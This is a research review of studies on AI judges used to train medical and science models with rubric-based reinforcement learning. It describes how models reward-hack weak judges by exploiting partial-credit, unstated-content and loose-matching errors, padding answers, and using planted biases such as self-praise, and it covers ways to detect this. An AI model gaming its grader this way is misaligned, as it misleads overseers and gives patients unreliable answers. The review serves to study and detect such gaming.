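No published experiment appears to have trained the same model on expert, crowd and AI preference labels in law, medicine, security or software. The closest comparison uses only AI labels on general chatbot questions. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) had three AI judges label preferences for the same 80,000 queries, then used DPO to train a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each judge's labels. The copies scored 51.9, 53.8 and 55.4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, up from 18.3 before training. The intervals for the three scores overlap. An AI judge also grades Arena-Hard, so the scores don't show which copy experts would prefer.

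There is just as little evidence on agents. Gupta and Joshi say that no training studies of agent verification exist yet. The smartphone study by Wang and colleagues is an exception. Training with more accurate judges produced better agents in that study, but using a phone requires no professional expertise.

In a direct test, experts, crowdworkers and an AI judge would label the same pairs of legal memos or software patches. Researchers would train one copy of a model on each set of labels, and other experts would grade the copies' work without knowing which copy produced it. If one of the three original sources did the grading, it could favor the copy trained on its own labels.

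## A medical model trained against a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) isolated how the quality of an AI judge affects the training of a medical model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained copies of one model on the same medical questions and rubrics, and changed only the judge that supplied the reward. Reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, released the study in May.

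Each copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, was trained with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions. Every question has its own rubric, and the reward is the share of the rubric's points that the judge awards. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. Two more runs repeated the comparison on science questions. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded answers against the same rubrics for evaluation only.

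Before choosing the judges, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each candidate's verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model. The error columns show errors as a share of all medical criteria.

| Judge | Agreement, medical | Wrongly credited | Wrongly rejected | Agreement, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% |
| Strong | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% |

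The untrained model earned about 29% of the medical points. If it also met about 29% of the criteria, the weak judge had a false positive rate of 15% and a false negative rate of 23%, so its $J$ was about 0.62. At that level, random errors alone should only slow learning. The strong judge's $J$ was about 0.82.

### The exploitation rate

A rising reward can mean that the model is improving or that it is learning to trigger the judge's mistakes. To tell these apart, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and measured how many of them the whole panel rejected:

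$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{points for newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{points for all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each.

| Criteria | Judge at step 100 | Judge at step 125 | Panel models rejecting it at step 125 | In the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Met | Met | 0 | Not new |
| 3 | Met | Met | 3 | Wrong, but not new |
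| 4 | Met | Not met | 3 | Not credited |
| 5, 6 | Not met | Met | 3 | New and incorrect |
| 7 | Not met | Met | 2 | New, not counted as incorrect |
| 8, 9 | Not met | Met | 0 | New and correct |
| 10 | Not met | Not met | 3 | Not credited |

The reward doubles from 4 points to 8. Five criteria are newly credited, and the panel unanimously rejects two of them, so the exploitation rate is 2/5, or 40%. A majority vote would also reject criterion 7, which would raise the rate to 60%.

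The rate leaves out old mistakes such as criterion 3, so it doesn't measure what share of the total reward is undeserved. It can also rise simply because real improvements become rarer.

### Results with the two judges

The exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% under the weak medical judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one, with no upward trend. In the science runs, it rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% under the weak medical judge and climbed by about 25 points.

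Training against the weak judge still improved the model. Its medical score, counting only criteria that all three panel models accepted, rose from 25% to 38% by step 250, then slipped to 36% by step 450. Results were similar on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, with GPT-4.1 grading answers to 1,000 of its conversations.

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
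| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The paper reports that the weak-judge model lost a quarter of its gain after step 200, but the published scores show a loss of 1.5 points from a 7.8-point gain, which is closer to a fifth. The final 3.9-point gap between the two models is more informative than this decline, though each judge was used in only one medical run with this model.

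*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by Scale AI, found the same divergence in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. It again used GPT-4o-mini for the reward, but the stronger judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the hard subset of HealthBench, Claude's score for the model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. GPT-4o-mini's errors were almost all in the model's favor. At step 600 it credited 87.7% of the positive criteria, compared with Claude's 48.7%, and it rejected only 2.5% that Claude accepted.

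Their partial remedy is to leave a random 30–50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that the model can't rely on any one criterion. The largest medical gain was three points, in a 4-billion-parameter model whose late score rose from 23.2 to 26.2. But a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Developers may be able to notice the divergence without paying for a panel. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what rubrics usually require. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. The weak judges' own scores kept rising until about the end of training, so developers could not have used them to notice the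 divergence.

### Three recurring judge errors

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that the panel unanimously rejected. GPT-5.4 described why the judge was wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common.

The criteria in the table come from a question in RubricHub, the data set that supplied the training rubrics. A patient who recently had ankle surgery asks why one foot turns red when it touches the floor. The answers are invented to show each error.

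| Error | Share | What the criterion requires | Answer wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | 36.0% | Connects the redness to the surgery, the time in a cast and early recovery | Mentions only the surgery |
| Unstated content | 34.6% | Explains that gravity makes blood pool in a lowered foot, and contrasts this with elevation | Only recommends raising the foot |
| Loose topical matching | 29.4% | Notes that a cast weakens the muscle pump and stiffens the vessels | States that casts can affect circulation |

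The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that rubric grading has fundamental limits, but the way people or models write criteria may explain some of the errors. The first criterion in the table contains three conditions, although RubricHub's own rules call for one per criterion. Splitting it would remove the opportunity for partial credit without changing the judge. The proportions are also tentative, since AI models sorted the errors and the paper reports no human check.

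### Faults that the rubric leaves out

All these errors are judge failures, in which the judge gives credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet. A rubric failure can happen even with a perfect judge. Suppose an answer about the red foot lists every required warning sign but also claims that the redness proves the bone has healed. If no criterion covers false claims, the answer gets full marks.

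To look for rubric failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained against the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers overall and on five qualities, from 1 to 7.

| Rating without the rubric | Untrained | Trained |
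|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics largely explain this pattern. About 90% of their points are for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and only 8.6% are for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the model's share of the inclusion points from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the avoidance points fell slightly. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

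The model probably did much of its learning about what to include in an answer rather than about medicine. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave the untrained model the rubric along with the question, it earned 75% of the points, far more than the model trained against the weak judge earned at any stage of training without seeing the rubric.

Longer answers also contained more false claims. For a given question, the number of false claims tended to rise with the inclusion score, but the proportion of claims that were false did not. The rubrics seem to have led to longer answers without making each claim less reliable, though a patient would still read more false claims. These are correlations, and nobody retrained the model with a corrected rubric to test whether the rubrics were the cause.

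The penalties are missing partly because judges apply them inaccurately. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, trained a model with criteria that deduct points for faults, and it scored 63.2 on HealthBench, compared with 66.2 for a model trained without them. They attribute the lower score to the grader's low accuracy on negative criteria, and kept only positive ones. But about three quarters of HealthBench's points reward responses for including particular content, so it is a poor test of what a rubric loses without penalties.

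A better judge still reduced the damage. Training with the weak judge lowered GPT-5.4's overall rating of the medical answers, given without the rubric, by 2.26 points, compared with 0.95 for the strong judge. In science the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The decline was thus 58% smaller with the strong judge in medicine and 81% smaller in science. The remaining decline can't all be due to the rubrics, because the strong judge made mistakes too.

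The graders without the rubric also had a standard to follow. Their instructions list conciseness as a quality, call for special attention to factual correctness, and place an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. The last instruction closely describes the trained model's likely faults and may have lowered its scores. The experiment shows that the rubric conflicts with another reasonable standard, but it doesn't show which answers would serve patients better.

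The size of the conflict also depends on which questions are used. Where both methods had a majority winner, the graders without the rubric chose the untrained model 82% of the time on RubricHub questions and 57% of the time on HealthBench conversations.

### How much the panel can establish

Physicians had little part in this experiment. AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, drafted RubricHub's criteria, merged them and added stricter ones to separate good answers from excellent ones. This can produce odd medical standards. Yang and colleagues reproduce a rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The rubric requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", a section titled "Upper Age Limit" and at least two uses of each of two synonyms. A judge that enforced these criteria perfectly would still reward wording that few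 physicians would care about.

Li and colleagues compared AI and human verdicts on 940 criteria. Agreement (kappa) was 0.58 for a judge with 7 billion parameters and 0.74–0.80 for judges with 30 billion or more. This comparison tests whether people and models apply the criteria alike, not whether the criteria describe good medical advice.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with human experts on a separate set of answers to 100 medical and 100 science questions. The experts marked about 3,200 criteria in each field.

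| Grader | Macro F1 with medical experts |
|---|---|
| Weak judge | 76.3 |
| Strong judge | 80.2 |
| Individual panel models | 79.7–80.9 |
| Unanimous rejection by the panel | 80.5 |

By this measure the strong judge is as accurate as the panel models, so when the panel rejects something the strong judge credited, there is little reason to assume the panel is right. Some of the 15–21% may be the panel's mistakes. The rise under the weak judge is better evidence of exploitation, because a panel that was always too strict would make the exploitation rate higher throughout, but wouldn't by itself make it climb during training.

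Requiring all three models to agree didn't bring the verdicts closer to those of the experts. This is probably because the models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges would carry as much information as a panel of $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\phi$:

$$n = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

In that study, the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors had been independent. If the errors of the three models on the Scale AI panel are as correlated as these, that panel is equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

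No physician judged the trained medical model's answers. The experts' labels cover answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which were not trained against either judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models trained against reasoning judges learned to produce answers that also misled the stronger judge used to evaluate them. The exploitation rate would miss undeserved credit if even one panel model accepted it. Physicians could test for this by grading answers from both models without knowing which model wrote each one, first with the rubric and then without it.

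### Adding a known bias to the judge

The weak and strong judges differ in many ways, so the Scale AI experiment can't show which of the weak judge's habits the model exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026). They trained Qwen3-4B on an AI judge's rubric scores, which run from 0 to 1, and added 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a warm closing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. They could see when the model began to exploit the bonus by comparing the score with and without it.

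The model exploited the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Training with the unaltered judge raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. In the three HealthBench runs where it exploited a bonus, its final score was between 36.1 and 44.4. Because the runs differed only in the bonus, the comparison is much more direct evidence that a systematic judge error can undo the benefit of training.

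The model learned to exploit a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, it began exploiting warm closings at step 68 but self-praise only at step 460. Self-praise did the most damage, leaving the model well below its score before training. A developer who checked only the first few hundred steps would have missed this drop.

The planted biases are cruder than most real ones. A bonus worth half the scale is also large, although smaller and larger bonuses gave similar patterns in two of the settings. All the runs used one small model. The unaltered judge is also an AI model with biases of its own. Two of the researchers, neither of them a physician, checked its scores at 24 training steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

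Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that looks for exploitation in training logs. Without access to the unaltered scores, it detected exploitation in all six runs where it occurred and estimated when it began to within about 20 steps on average. They don't report testing the agent on the two runs where the model did not exploit the bonus, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.
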